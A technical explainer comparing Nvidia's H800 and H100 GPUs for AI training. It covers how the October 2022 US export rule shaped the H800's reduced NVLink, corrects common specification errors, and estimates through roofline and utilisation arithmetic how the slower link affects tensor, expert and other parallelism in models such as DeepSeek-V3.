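# Nvidia's H800 and H100 in AI training: bandwidth, achieved utilisation and estimates of Chinese compute

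## What the H800 is and what was removed from the H100

The H800 is a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia sold in China in 2023. It is a modified version of the H100, Nvidia's flagship AI chip at the time and part of its "Hopper" generation, which US export rules had barred from China in October 2022. The version for training servers keeps the H100's full speed at AI arithmetic and its full memory speed. Nvidia cut the speed of the link between GPUs in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and removed nearly all of the chip's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

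Chinese companies have trained large models on H800s. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a training cluster of 2,048 H800s. Anyone estimating how much training a stock of H800s can do has to decide whether to count each one as a whole H100 or a fraction of one. That depends on how much of a training run the GPUs spend waiting for the link between them, whose speed is only one of several that matter.

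### The speeds that matter in training

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Nvidia's chips do this in tensor cores, specialised cores that multiply matrices and add up the results (Nvidia, 2022). **Peak throughput** is the most arithmetic operations a chip can do per second if its tensor cores are never idle. It is measured in FLOP/s, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. Peak throughput depends on the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8 bits, and Hopper chips do FP8 arithmetic at twice the BF16 rate. The server version of the H100 peaks at 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8.

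These figures are easy to misread. Nvidia's H100 datasheet prints 1,979 for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, with a footnote explaining that both assume "sparsity", a feature that doubles the rate when the matrices contain zeros in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training does not use it, so the printed tensor-core numbers need halving. (The number 1,979 is thus both the BF16 figure with sparsity and the FP8 figure without it.)

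Programs fall short of the H800's peak even in ideal conditions. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture*, tested a plug-in version with a 16-bit peak of 756.5 TFLOP/s. They repeatedly ran only Hopper's newest matrix instruction on one GPU, without training a model. With matrices full of zeros, the card reached about 730 TFLOP/s. With random numbers and results added up in 32-bit precision, it reached about 665 TFLOP/s, roughly an eighth below the peak, because it came close to its 350-watt power limit and slowed its clock.

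**Memory bandwidth** is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory that hold the model's numbers. The server H100 has 80 GB of HBM and moves 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). At 989 trillion BF16 operations per second, the chip must do about 295 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its tensor cores busy. The large matrix multiplications in training can reach this ratio because each parameter the chip fetches is used for thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. Generating text for a single user involves only about one operation per byte, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), so memory bandwidth limits the speed and most of the arithmetic capacity sits idle.

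A large model does not fit on one GPU. The same guide gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which take up 140 GB in BF16. Training also has to store the gradients, which indicate how to adjust each parameter, and the optimizer's running averages, bringing the total to about 560 GB. That fills seven 80 GB cards, not counting intermediate results. The work therefore has to be split across many GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results.

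Inside a server, which usually holds eight GPUs, this exchange runs over **NVLink**, Nvidia's own fast link. The H100's 900 GB/s counts both directions together. In each direction it is 450 GB/s, the figure that *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025) gives for Nvidia's H100 cluster Eos. The H800's 400 GB/s is likewise 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 GB/s is achievable, according to Zhao and colleagues. Comparing the H800's 200 GB/s with the H100's 900 GB/s mixes one-way and two-way figures and makes the H800's link look half as fast as it is.

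Data travels between servers over a slower network, usually InfiniBand. A 400-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand adapter carries 50 GB/s in each direction. If every GPU has such an adapter, NVLink is nine times as fast as the network on an H100 server and four times as fast on an H800 server.

The network between servers is not part of the GPU, so no export version of the chip determines its speed, and clusters with the same number of H800s can have different network bandwidth. DeepSeek gave each eight-GPU server eight 400-gigabit adapters, partly to make up for the slower NVLink. *SMC-AI* (2026), which reports physics simulations on H800s, used eight-GPU servers with 4 × 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth each, half as much per GPU as DeepSeek's.

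### A worked example of utilisation

**Model FLOP utilisation** (MFU) is the rate at which a training run performs the arithmetic the model requires, divided by the chips' peak throughput. It excludes extra work added by the software, such as recomputing results to save memory.

DeepSeek's figures allow a small calculation. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, 2,048 H800s training DeepSeek-V3 processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. That is about 1,542 tokens per second per GPU. Each token requires about 250 billion operations. Hence:

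1,542 tokens/s × 250 billion FLOP per token ≈ 385 TFLOP/s per GPU

385 ÷ 989 ≈ 39% MFU

This matches the 38.9% that Zhao and colleagues report. They also report 43.7% for the same run. The higher figure counts the whole attention matrix (attention is the step in which the model relates each token to the others), while the lower one counts only the half that a language model needs, since a token can only draw on the tokens before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses a common shortcut that leaves out the attention matrix and counts six operations per parameter per token, two for running the model forward and four for working out the corrections to its parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the shortcut gives 342 TFLOP/s, or 35%.

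The same run therefore has an MFU of 35%, 39% or 44%, depending on how its operations are counted. The choice of denominator is also a convention. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8 but divided by the BF16 peak; dividing by the FP8 peak would halve all three percentages. A gap of a few points between an H800 run and an H100 run means little unless both teams are known to have calculated MFU the same way.

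### How an export rule produced the chip

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce issued the rule that led to the H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new category of controlled chip, 3A090, which took effect on 21 October. Exports to China in this category needed a licence, and the bureau would review most applications with a presumption of denial. A digital chip fell into the category only if it met both of these conditions:

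- It could exchange 600 GB/s or more with other chips, adding up both directions and all inputs and outputs. Traffic to and from "volatile memories" did not count.
- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, came to 4,800 or more. The bureau's own example is 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. Figures with sparsity did not count.

The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. It exactly met the threshold on the first test and scored 4,992 on the second. The H100 scored about 15,800 on the second test, more than three times the threshold.

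Nvidia could make a legal chip by staying under either the performance limit or the transfer-rate limit. Meeting the performance limit would have meant reducing the H100's arithmetic performance by about 70%, whereas meeting the transfer-rate limit required only a slower link, so Nvidia slowed the link. Customers could not be able to reverse the change, because the rule also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the higher rate.

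The wording of the first condition may also explain why Nvidia cut NVLink to 400 GB/s rather than, say, 500. The H100 datasheet lists another 128 GB/s for PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of the computer. With NVLink at 400 GB/s, the two add up to 528 GB/s, safely under the limit. With NVLink at 500 GB/s, they would add up to 628 GB/s, which is over it. Nvidia has not published its reasoning, so this is only an inference from the arithmetic.

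HBM loses its contents without power, so it fell under the exemption for volatile memory, and the bureau did not count traffic between a GPU and its HBM. Slowing the memory would therefore not have helped make the H800 legal.

The cut to 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues attribute both cuts to regulatory compliance, but cutting FP64 doesn't lower the chip's score under 3A090. That score is the highest across all number formats, and the H100's 64-bit score, about 4,300 (67 TFLOP/s times 64 bits), is not its highest. The October 2022 rule also restricted items bound for supercomputers in China, and scientific supercomputing relies mainly on 64-bit arithmetic, so this may be the reason. The FP64 cut makes no practical difference to AI training.

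Nvidia first slowed the chip-to-chip connection on an older chip, the A100, and began selling the modified version as the A800 in November 2022. Lenovo Press, the server maker's documentation site, lists only one difference between the two, an NVLink speed of 400 GB/s on the A800 and 600 GB/s on the A100. The H800 followed on 21 March 2023. Nellis and Lee (2023), in *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, reported for Reuters that the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it. Nvidia's spokesperson declined to say how it differed from the H100, but a source in the Chinese chip industry said the main change was a chip-to-chip transfer rate of about half the H100's.

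Legal sales lasted well under a year. In October 2023 the US government tightened the rule, and Hetzner (2023), in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, reported that Nvidia could no longer sell the two modified chips to Chinese customers. (Its later chip for China, the H20, has a fast link and far less arithmetic.)

### Four cards under two names

The H100 and H800 each come as an SXM module, which sits on a shared board in eight-GPU training servers, and as a PCIe card, which plugs into a slot in an ordinary server. The PCIe version is weaker in both cases. It has 114 of the chip's processing blocks switched on, compared with 132 in the SXM module, and it has an older type of HBM and about half the power limit.

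| | H100 SXM | H800 SXM | H100 PCIe | H800 PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | 989 | 989 | 756 | 756 |
| FP8 peak (TFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| FP64 peak (TFLOP/s) | 34 (67 on tensor cores) | about 1 | 26 (51 on tensor cores) | 0.8 |
| Memory | 80 GB HBM3 | 80 GB HBM3 | 80 GB HBM2e | 80 GB HBM2e |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 600 | 400 (some reports: 300) |

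The H100 columns come from Nvidia's datasheet, with the BF16 and FP8 tensor-core figures halved to remove sparsity. The best evidence for the H800 SXM comes from people who run the chips. DeepSeek's utilisation figures imply the same BF16 peak as the H100's, since 385 TFLOPS is 38.9% of 989 TFLOPS. Zhao and colleagues name only the cuts to 64-bit compute and NVLink bandwidth as differences from the H100. *SMC-AI* gives the H800 SXM module 80 GB of HBM3, 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) lists the same FP8 peak, memory size and memory bandwidth for both chips. Only the link bandwidth differs, at 360 GB/s for the H100 and 160 GB/s for the H800, each 80% of the chip's one-way rate.

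The 64-bit figure for the H800 SXM has weaker support. It comes from a trade publication article, The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, which puts the cap at 1 TFLOP/s. The article gets some other hardware details wrong. It describes the H800 SXM as otherwise the same as the H100, which omits the NVLink cut, and it guesses that DeepSeek had 100-gigabit InfiniBand, a quarter of the real speed. But two vendors, Integral System and AFOX (in its *TESLA H800* listing), give 0.8 TFLOP/s for the smaller PCIe card, so a figure near 1 for the SXM module is credible.

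Sources give different figures for the H800 PCIe's NVLink bandwidth. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023) gives 300 GB/s, and Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* gives roughly the same. Both articles date from the launch, when Nvidia was refusing to give details, and they seem to share an origin. Data Center Dynamics cites the Reuters report of a cut by "about half", which would reduce the H100 PCIe's 600 GB/s to about 300. AFOX's listing, a full specification table for the card, gives 400 GB/s.

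The 400 GB/s figure is probably right, because it comes from a seller of the product and matches both the A800 and the H800 SXM. It isn't certain, because the export rule allowed either speed and none of these documents is Nvidia's own. The difference matters little for training large models. According to Integral System, NVLink on the PCIe cards runs over bridges that join two GPUs, so a laboratory would not choose these cards for that work.

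### Why people think the H800 has slower memory

Many descriptions of the H800 include a cut in memory bandwidth. For the SXM module, the one in DeepSeek's cluster, this is wrong.

The Next Platform's article makes the common mistake of comparing a plug-in H800 PCIe card with an H100 SXM server module. It says that the H800 PCIe has some of its cores deactivated and its memory bandwidth "cut by 39 percent", from the base H100's 3.35 TB/s to 2 TB/s. Both bandwidth figures are correct, but the H100 PCIe also has 2 TB/s. Integral System's side-by-side listing of the two PCIe cards shows the same memory, bandwidth and number of cores, with 64-bit arithmetic as the clear difference. The lower bandwidth therefore reflects the ordinary gap between Nvidia's PCIe cards and SXM modules rather than an export restriction.

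Careful measurements can add to the same confusion. Luo and colleagues measured a memory bandwidth of 1,861 GB/s on their H800, or 91% of its nominal 2,039 GB/s. They state that they tested the PCIe card, but several of their results tables label it only "H800". A reader who looks only at those tables will find a figure a little over half of the H100's 3.35 TB/s.

Some specification sites have a separate error. Technical City's *H800 SXM5* page lists the correct module but gives its memory bandwidth as 1,681 GB/s, almost exactly half the true figure, probably because somebody lost a factor of two when converting the memory's clock speed into a transfer rate. Some of the confusion may also come from people using "bandwidth" for both the memory and the link. A report that Nvidia halved the H800's bandwidth is roughly true if it means NVLink, but false if it means the HBM.

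The mix-up also distorts estimates of training. Using the PCIe card's peak of 756 TFLOP/s for DeepSeek's chips, instead of their actual peak of 989, understates the arithmetic capacity of each H800 by almost a quarter. It also overstates how efficiently DeepSeek's software uses the chips, because the achieved 385 TFLOP/s is 51% of 756 but only 39% of 989.

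## Calculating where the slower link costs time

The server H800 matches the server H100 in AI arithmetic and memory speed, so if it trains a model more slowly on an otherwise identical cluster, the cause is the slower link between GPUs. The time lost depends on how much data the run sends over that link and how much arithmetic the GPUs can do during the transfer. A few divisions are enough to estimate both.

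### Operations per byte

Engineers usually start with a "roofline", a simple upper bound on a chip's speed. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google researchers, lists three limits: how fast the chip does arithmetic, how fast it moves data, and how much data it can hold. The first two determine how long a step's arithmetic and data movement each take. If the chip does both at once, the step takes as long as the slower one.

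Whether arithmetic or data transfer takes longer in a step depends on the step's **arithmetic intensity**, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. Lamy-Poirier (2021), in *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism*, calls a step compute-bound if the arithmetic finishes last and data-bound if the transfer does. The threshold between them is the chip's peak throughput divided by its bandwidth. For memory, the threshold on both server chips is the figure given earlier, about 295 operations per byte.

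Adding two lists of numbers takes about a sixth of an operation per byte, so the tensor cores would be idle almost the whole time. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes 341 operations per byte, just above the threshold, and larger matrices are well above it.

Training involves many steps below the threshold, especially in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which send each token to only a few of many sub-networks called experts. According to *expert parallelism*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, Nvidia found that matrix multiplications take about 70% of the running time in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but only 50% in MoE models. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok's owner ByteDance, gives routing tokens and rearranging them in memory as examples of steps that depend on memory speed. Such steps lower MFU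 equally on the H800 and the H100, so a low MFU on H800s is weak evidence that NVLink is the problem.

The same division works for the links between chips. It should use the one-way speed, because a GPU can send and receive at full speed at the same time.

| Where the data travels | H100 speed (GB/s) | H800 speed (GB/s) | H100 threshold (operations per byte) | H800 threshold (operations per byte) |
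|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own memory | 3,350 | 3,350 | 295 | 295 |
| NVLink, one way | 450 | 200 | 2,200 | 4,900 |
| Network adapter, one way | 50 | 50 | 19,800 | 19,800 |

(The textbook's GPU chapter, How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs*, credits the H800 with 300 GB/s one way, which would put its NVLink threshold at 3,300. The 200 GB/s here comes from Zhao and colleagues, who run the chips.)

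This calculation assumes that a GPU can send data and calculate at the same time without either slowing the other. A step that does more than 4,900 operations per byte sent over NVLink takes equally long on the H800 and the H100. Below 2,200 operations per byte, the link limits the speed of both chips, and the H800 takes 2.25 times as long. Between those two figures, the link limits only the H800, and the H100 runs as fast as it can calculate.

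If a GPU stops calculating whenever it sends data, the H800 loses time at any intensity, because a transfer that takes 1 millisecond over the H100's NVLink takes 2.25 milliseconds over the H800's. Each transfer therefore adds 1.25 times its H100 duration, so a job that spends 10% of its time on NVLink transfers on H100s would take 12.5% longer on H800s.

Other export chips offer a rough check on this reasoning. The H20 has a BF16 peak of only 148 TFLOP/s and the full 450 GB/s link, so its threshold is about 330 operations per byte, compared with 1,560 for the A800. Traffic between GPUs should therefore take up a much smaller share of time on H20s, and *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025) reports this result from timing a layer of a 12-billion-parameter model. Its method for hiding the traffic also gained far less on H20s than on A800s, because there was less to hide. The H800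 has the A800's link and more than three times its arithmetic, so its threshold is the highest of the three.

### What each kind of parallelism sends

Laboratories split training across many GPUs in four main ways and usually combine several of them. Each method requires the GPUs to exchange different data. In the table, "activations" are the intermediate results that pass from one layer of the model to the next.

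| Method | What the GPUs send | How often | Usual link | Slower on H800s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients and updated parameters | Once per update of the model | Network | Only the part inside a server |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations | Where one group of layers hands over to the next | Network | Only if neighbouring groups share a server |
| Tensor parallelism | Activations | Four times per layer, in each direction | NVLink | Yes |
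| Expert parallelism | Tokens' activations, to the experts and back | Twice per MoE layer, in each direction | NVLink within a server, network beyond it | Only the part inside a server |

"Direction" here means the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, or the backward pass, in which training works out the gradients.

According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), Nvidia's H100 server has one 50 GB/s network adapter per GPU. DeepSeek's H800 servers also have one 50 GB/s adapter per GPU. Zhao and colleagues assume about 40 GB/s from each adapter in practice. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which models training time on H100s, also assumes 40 GB/s for data-parallel traffic.

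In **data parallelism**, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, the set of tokens used for one update. The groups then sum their gradients and share the updated parameters. The backward pass takes four operations per parameter per token. In BF16, each update also transfers four bytes per parameter, two for the gradient and two for the new value. The number of operations per byte therefore equals the number of tokens each GPU processes per update.

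How To Scale Your Model puts the minimum at about 2,500 tokens per GPU on H100s if all eight adapters in a server share the work. Llama 3, Meta's dense model, used only about 1,000, but it also split each copy of the model into 16 groups of layers, which cut data-parallel traffic 16-fold. MoE models need far more tokens per GPU because they must synchronise all their parameters, even though each token uses only a minority of them. For an OpenAI model with 128 experts, four active per token, the textbook calculates a minimum of about 79,000 tokens per GPU.

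The H800 can also lose time in data-parallel training. If every GPU in a server holds its own copy of the model, the eight must combine their gradients over NVLink before the server sends them out. On an H100 server, this step is faster than the network transfer, so it adds no time. On an H800 server, NVLink is the slower stage, and the minimum rises to roughly 4,300 tokens per GPU. This matters for small models. Engineers normally spread each copy of a large model over at least a whole server, so its data-parallel traffic crosses only the network and takes the same time on both chips.

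**Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of GPUs a few consecutive layers. Each group processes the batch in small portions, called microbatches, and passes the resulting activations to the next group. These transfers need little bandwidth. In a model that represents each token by 8,192 numbers, a microbatch of 8,192 tokens produces 134 MB of activations in BF16. If eight GPUs share the transfer, each sends 17 MB, which takes about a third of a millisecond over a 50 GB/s adapter. Computing five layers of the same model takes the eight GPUs more than ten milliseconds.

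The main cost of a pipeline is the "bubble", the time GPUs spend idle while it fills and empties. Lamy-Poirier gives the added time as the number of stages minus one, divided by the number of microbatches. With 16 stages and 64 microbatches that is 23%, whatever the speed of the links. (Newer schedules shrink it considerably.)

**Tensor parallelism** splits individual matrices across GPUs, which then have to exchange activations several times within every layer. Adding GPUs reduces the arithmetic each one does but hardly changes the traffic per GPU. Jin and colleagues report that simply extending tensor parallelism beyond one server can make communication take more than half of the running time. Engineers therefore tend to keep it inside the server, where the H800's links are slower than the H100's.

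How To Scale Your Model derives a limit for the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. The number of operations per byte sent between GPUs equals the block's inner width divided by the number of GPUs sharing it. Llama 3 70B has an inner width of 28,672. At peak speed and with perfect overlap of computation and communication, an H100 server could split the block over 13 GPUs before the link became the bottleneck. On the H800 the limit is just under six, so the usual eight-way split exceeds the H800's limit but not the H100's.

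**Sequence parallelism** can reduce the communication needed to split attention across GPUs. In the version Jin and colleagues use, each GPU takes some of the tokens and keeps a complete copy of the attention parameters. For tensor parallelism, they give the attention traffic per GPU as 2*bsh*(*n* − 1)/*n* numbers, where *bs* is the number of tokens, *h* the model's width and *n* the number of GPUs. Sequence parallelism multiplies this by (2 + 2/*m*)/*n*, where *m* depends on the design of the attention. With eight GPUs and *m* = 4, as in ByteDance's 352-billion-parameter model, the traffic falls to 31% of the tensor-parallel amount. However, sequence parallelism uses some extra memory and has more parameters to synchronise.

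**Expert parallelism** puts whole experts on different GPUs. Each token's activations travel to its chosen experts and the results travel back. If each token goes to *k* experts and there are *n* GPUs, the feed-forward block needs *k*/*n* times as much traffic as it would with tensor parallelism. On eight GPUs, that is a quarter as much with two experts per token and the same amount with eight. Even with eight, expert parallelism keeps the matrices larger, which lets GPUs multiply them more efficiently.

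Expert traffic can be enormous once it leaves the server. Lockwood's notes work through DeepSeek-V3, with 4,096 tokens per GPU and eight experts per token. If nearly all those experts are on other GPUs, each GPU sends 468 MB per MoE layer and receives another 468 MB back after the experts have done their work. At 50 GB/s each transfer takes 9.4 ms, on H100s and H800s alike. (DeepSeek sends less than this, because it restricts each token to experts on at most four servers.)

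### Why a laboratory can't just pick the cheapest method

Pipeline parallelism sends the least data, but memory limits prevent using it for everything. The software engineer Edward Yang works through the constraints in a series of posts titled *DeepSeek-V3*. He begins with a roofline, the best speed the hardware could allow, and plans to add real-world corrections until his performance model predicts what a recording of an actual run would show. The first post, *An infra-oriented diagram of the DeepSeek-V3 architecture*, lays out the LLM's matrix multiplications, which supply the operation counts for the rest of the analysis.

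The second post, *Memory*, is about how DeepSeek-V3 fits on 2,048 GPUs with 80 GB each. Stored naively, its parameters, gradients, optimizer data and activations would need more than 100 times the memory of one H100. The experts have over 40 times as many parameters as the rest of the model's layers, so Yang starts by spreading them across GPUs. Yang also divides the optimizer's data among the data-parallel copies, but the model still doesn't fit.

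ZeRO-3 goes further and divides the parameters and gradients among the copies as well. Yang rules this out because the run would either exhaust its memory or spend its time waiting for communication. Communication is a problem because, as Lamy-Poirier explains, GPUs that don't keep the parameters they need must fetch them again for every microbatch. Yang therefore adds pipeline parallelism, then saves more memory by storing some activations in fewer bits and recalculating others in the backward pass. This leaves about 18 GiB free on each GPU.

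The H800 has as much memory as the server H100, so any way of splitting a model that fits on server H100s also fits on the same number of H800s. An H800 owner may still prefer a different split to keep traffic off NVLink.

### A tensor-parallel layer on both chips

This example uses one layer of a dense model that represents each token with 8,192 numbers, the same width as Llama 3 70B. Eight GPUs in one server split the layer by tensor parallelism and run 8,192 tokens forward through it in BF16. A standard layer of this width has about 805 million parameters (12 × 8,192²), a third of them in attention and the rest in the feed-forward block.

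Chang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *FLUX*, describe how the feed-forward block usually works:

1. Each GPU starts with the activations of an eighth of the tokens. The GPUs exchange these until each has all 8,192 tokens, an operation called an all-gather.
2. Each GPU multiplies the activations by its own slice of the first matrix, then by its slice of the second. The result is one-eighth of the sum needed for every token.
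3. The GPUs add up these partial sums in a reduce-scatter, after which each holds the finished results for its own eighth of the tokens.

Attention follows the same pattern, so there are four exchanges per layer. In each one, a GPU sends seven-eighths of the full set of activations:

8,192 tokens × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes × 7/8 ≈ 117 MB

Four exchanges total about 470 MB per GPU. Transferring this takes 1.04 ms on an H100 at 450 GB/s and 2.35 ms on an H800 at 200 GB/s.

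Each parameter requires two operations per token in the forward pass:

805 million × 2 × 8,192 tokens ÷ 8 GPUs ≈ 1.65 trillion operations per GPU

At the peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the arithmetic takes 1.67 ms. Real programs don't reach that speed. At 65% of the peak, a reasonable round assumption, it takes about 2.6 ms.

With no overlap, the calculating and sending times add up. The layer takes 3.6 ms on H100s and 4.9 ms on H800s, or 36% longer. The **relative throughput**, which is tokens per second on H800s divided by tokens per second on the same number of H100s, is 0.73. If the arithmetic ran at its full peak, the layer would take 48% longer on H800s, so a slow link causes a larger percentage slowdown when the arithmetic is faster. With perfect overlap at the 65% rate, the H800 finishes its 2.35 ms of sending within its 2.6 ms of calculating, so the layer takes no longer than on the H100.

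Most real runs fall somewhere between these extremes. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* handles this for data-parallel traffic with a parameter η, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for as much as possible. A simple formula of this kind also works for the tensor-parallel layer. If *C* is the time for arithmetic and *L* the time on the link:

time = *C* + *L* − η × (the smaller of *C* and *L*)

**Exposed communication** is the time spent on communication that does not overlap with arithmetic. The next table shows how much longer the H800 takes than the H100 for the forward pass of this layer. The second column uses the links' nominal speeds. The third uses speeds achieved in practice, which are about 370 GB/s on the H100 according to How To Scale Your Model and about 160 GB/s on the H800 according to Zhao and colleagues.

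| Share of possible overlap achieved (η) | Extra time on H800, nominal link speeds | Extra time on H800, achieved link speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 22% |
| 1 | 0% | 14% |

In the last row, at the achieved speed, the H800 takes 2.9 ms to send its data and 2.6 ms to do the arithmetic, so some of the transfer is exposed even with perfect overlap. This example is close to the point where the H800 starts to wait, and modest changes in the assumptions can change whether it does.

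The H800's slower link matters less in the backward pass, which has about twice the arithmetic but, in the simplest implementation, sends the same amount of data, with the all-gathers and reduce-scatters swapped. Over both passes with no overlap, the H800 takes 27% longer than the H100 at nominal link speeds and 33% longer at achieved speeds. With perfect overlap, it takes no longer at nominal speeds and about 5% longer at achieved speeds.

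These numbers leave out several things, including the calculation of the attention matrix. For a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, this adds about 8% to the arithmetic and nothing to the traffic, so both chips have a little more time to complete their transfers while they compute.

The calculation also omits the ability of the switches connecting GPUs in an H100 server to add up partial results themselves. In theory, this raises the speed of an all-reduce (a reduce-scatter plus an all-gather) by about 75%. How To Scale Your Model reports a gain of about 30% in practice and notes that training seldom uses pure all-reduces.

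Transfer size also affects speed. The H100 gets near 370 GB/s only with very large transfers, and the textbook gives about 150 GB/s for an all-reduce of 58 MB. Each exchange in the example involves 134 MB of activations, so both chips may fall short of the speeds in the third column. If fixed delays cause some of the shortfall, they would add similar time on both chips and narrow the percentage gap between them.

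Perfect overlap (η = 1) is out of reach because sending data uses some of the same hardware as calculating. *FLUX* also notes that in tensor parallelism the arithmetic needs the very data that the GPUs are exchanging. Older methods cut a matrix multiplication into chunks and send one chunk while calculating another, but the smaller multiplications can leave much of the GPU idle. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) measured how much overlapping slows the arithmetic itself. For pipeline parallelism on an A100, the slowdown ranged from nothing to 5.4%. In one case on AMD's MI250 it reached 40%, and the run took 45% longer than it would have with ideal overlap. Even so, overlapping usually saves more time than the slowdown adds.

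A laboratory can also reduce the loss by splitting each layer over fewer GPUs. With four GPUs instead of eight, each does twice as much arithmetic and sends about 403 MB instead of 470 MB. Assuming no overlap and nominal link speeds, the H800's extra time in the forward pass drops from 36% to 19%. *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* reports training a 12-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, apparently A800s, with a common pipeline schedule. MFU was 47% with four-way tensor parallelism and 32% with eight-way. A smaller split needs more memory per GPU unless the pipeline gets longer, because each GPU holds more of every layer. DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism.

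### The ratio R for expert layers

MoE models replace most feed-forward blocks with experts. Jin and colleagues derive a ratio, *R*, of the time an expert layer spends on arithmetic to the time it spends on communication. If *R* is above 1, the arithmetic lasts long enough to hide the transfers.

The derivation follows one token to one expert. Each expert consists of three matrices, whose sides are the model's width *h* and the expert's own inner width *w*. Multiplying by all three takes 6*hw* operations, two for each of the 3*hw* parameters. The token's *h* numbers travel to the expert and *h* numbers travel back. In BF16 that makes 4*h* bytes. Dividing one by the other gives 3/2 × *w* operations per byte sent, and so:

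*R* = 3/2 × expert width × bandwidth ÷ peak throughput

The width of the model has cancelled out. The number of experts per token doesn't matter either, because sending a token to twice as many experts doubles both the arithmetic and the traffic. The total number of experts and the batch size drop out too. (The formula ignores the tokens that happen to be on the right GPU already. With eight GPUs and evenly spread tokens they are one in eight, and allowing for them raises *R* by a seventh.)

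DeepSeek-V3's experts are 2,048 wide, which gives 3,072 operations per byte. That falls between the H100's NVLink threshold of 2,200 and the H800's of 4,900. The ratio is about 1.4 on the H100 and 0.62 on the H800. Models with other expert widths come out very differently:

| Model | Expert width | *R* over H100 NVLink | *R* over H800 NVLink | *R* over the network, either chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
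| DeepSeekMoE | 1,408 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 1.4 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 6,400 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 14,336 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

Whether the cut to NVLink matters for an MoE model thus depends heavily on the width of its experts. On either chip, the arithmetic Mixtral's experts do for each token takes several times as long as the transfers inside a server, so it could hide them completely. An H800 needs experts about 3,300 wide to reach *R* = 1, compared with about 1,500 for an H100.

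An *R* of 0.62 means that the transfers take 1.6 times as long as the experts' arithmetic. Even with perfect overlap inside the expert layer, the GPU would be idle for more than a third of that layer's time. The whole run need not slow down by that much, because *R* counts only the experts, and a program that processes two microbatches at once, as DeepSeek's does, can hide one's transfers behind the other's attention arithmetic. The backward pass has twice the arithmetic of the forward pass for about the same traffic, so its *R* is about 1.2.

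The formula also assumes that both the arithmetic and the link run at full speed. The H800's forward figure rises from 0.62 to 0.96 if the arithmetic runs at 65% of its peak, then falls to 0.76 if the link also runs at 160 GB/s. *R* is best treated as a rough guide to where time may be lost, with an error of a few tens of per cent either way.

If DeepSeek-V3's GPUs sent a separate copy of each token over the network to every chosen expert, communication would take more than six times as long as the experts' arithmetic (last column of the table), and a faster NVLink would barely help. When a model has narrow experts spread over many servers, the first priority on both the H800 and the H100 is therefore to send less over the network. DeepSeek does this by sending a token only once to each server that holds any of its chosen experts. The GPUs there pass it along over NVLink, which makes NVLink's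 speed important again.

Training in FP8 changes both sides of the ratio. The peak doubles to 1,979 TFLOP/s, so the arithmetic takes half as long and *R* would halve if the traffic stayed in BF16. Sending everything in FP8 would halve the traffic as well and restore the original value. DeepSeek does something in between, sending tokens to the experts in FP8, at one byte per number, and returning the results in BF16, at two. The forward traffic falls from four bytes to three for each number in the token's activations:

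*R* = 2 × expert width × bandwidth ÷ FP8 peak

For experts 2,048 wide, this ratio is about 0.41 on the H800 and 0.93 on the H100, so in FP8 even the H100's full link falls slightly short. Both figures assume that FP8 doubles the speed of the arithmetic. Yang considers that optimistic for Hopper chips, which lose some of the gain to converting numbers to FP8 and rescaling them to preserve accuracy. If FP8 brought no speed-up, the H800's ratio would be 0.83, so the real value should lie between 0.41 and 0.83.

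## How DeepSeek-V3 was designed around the H800

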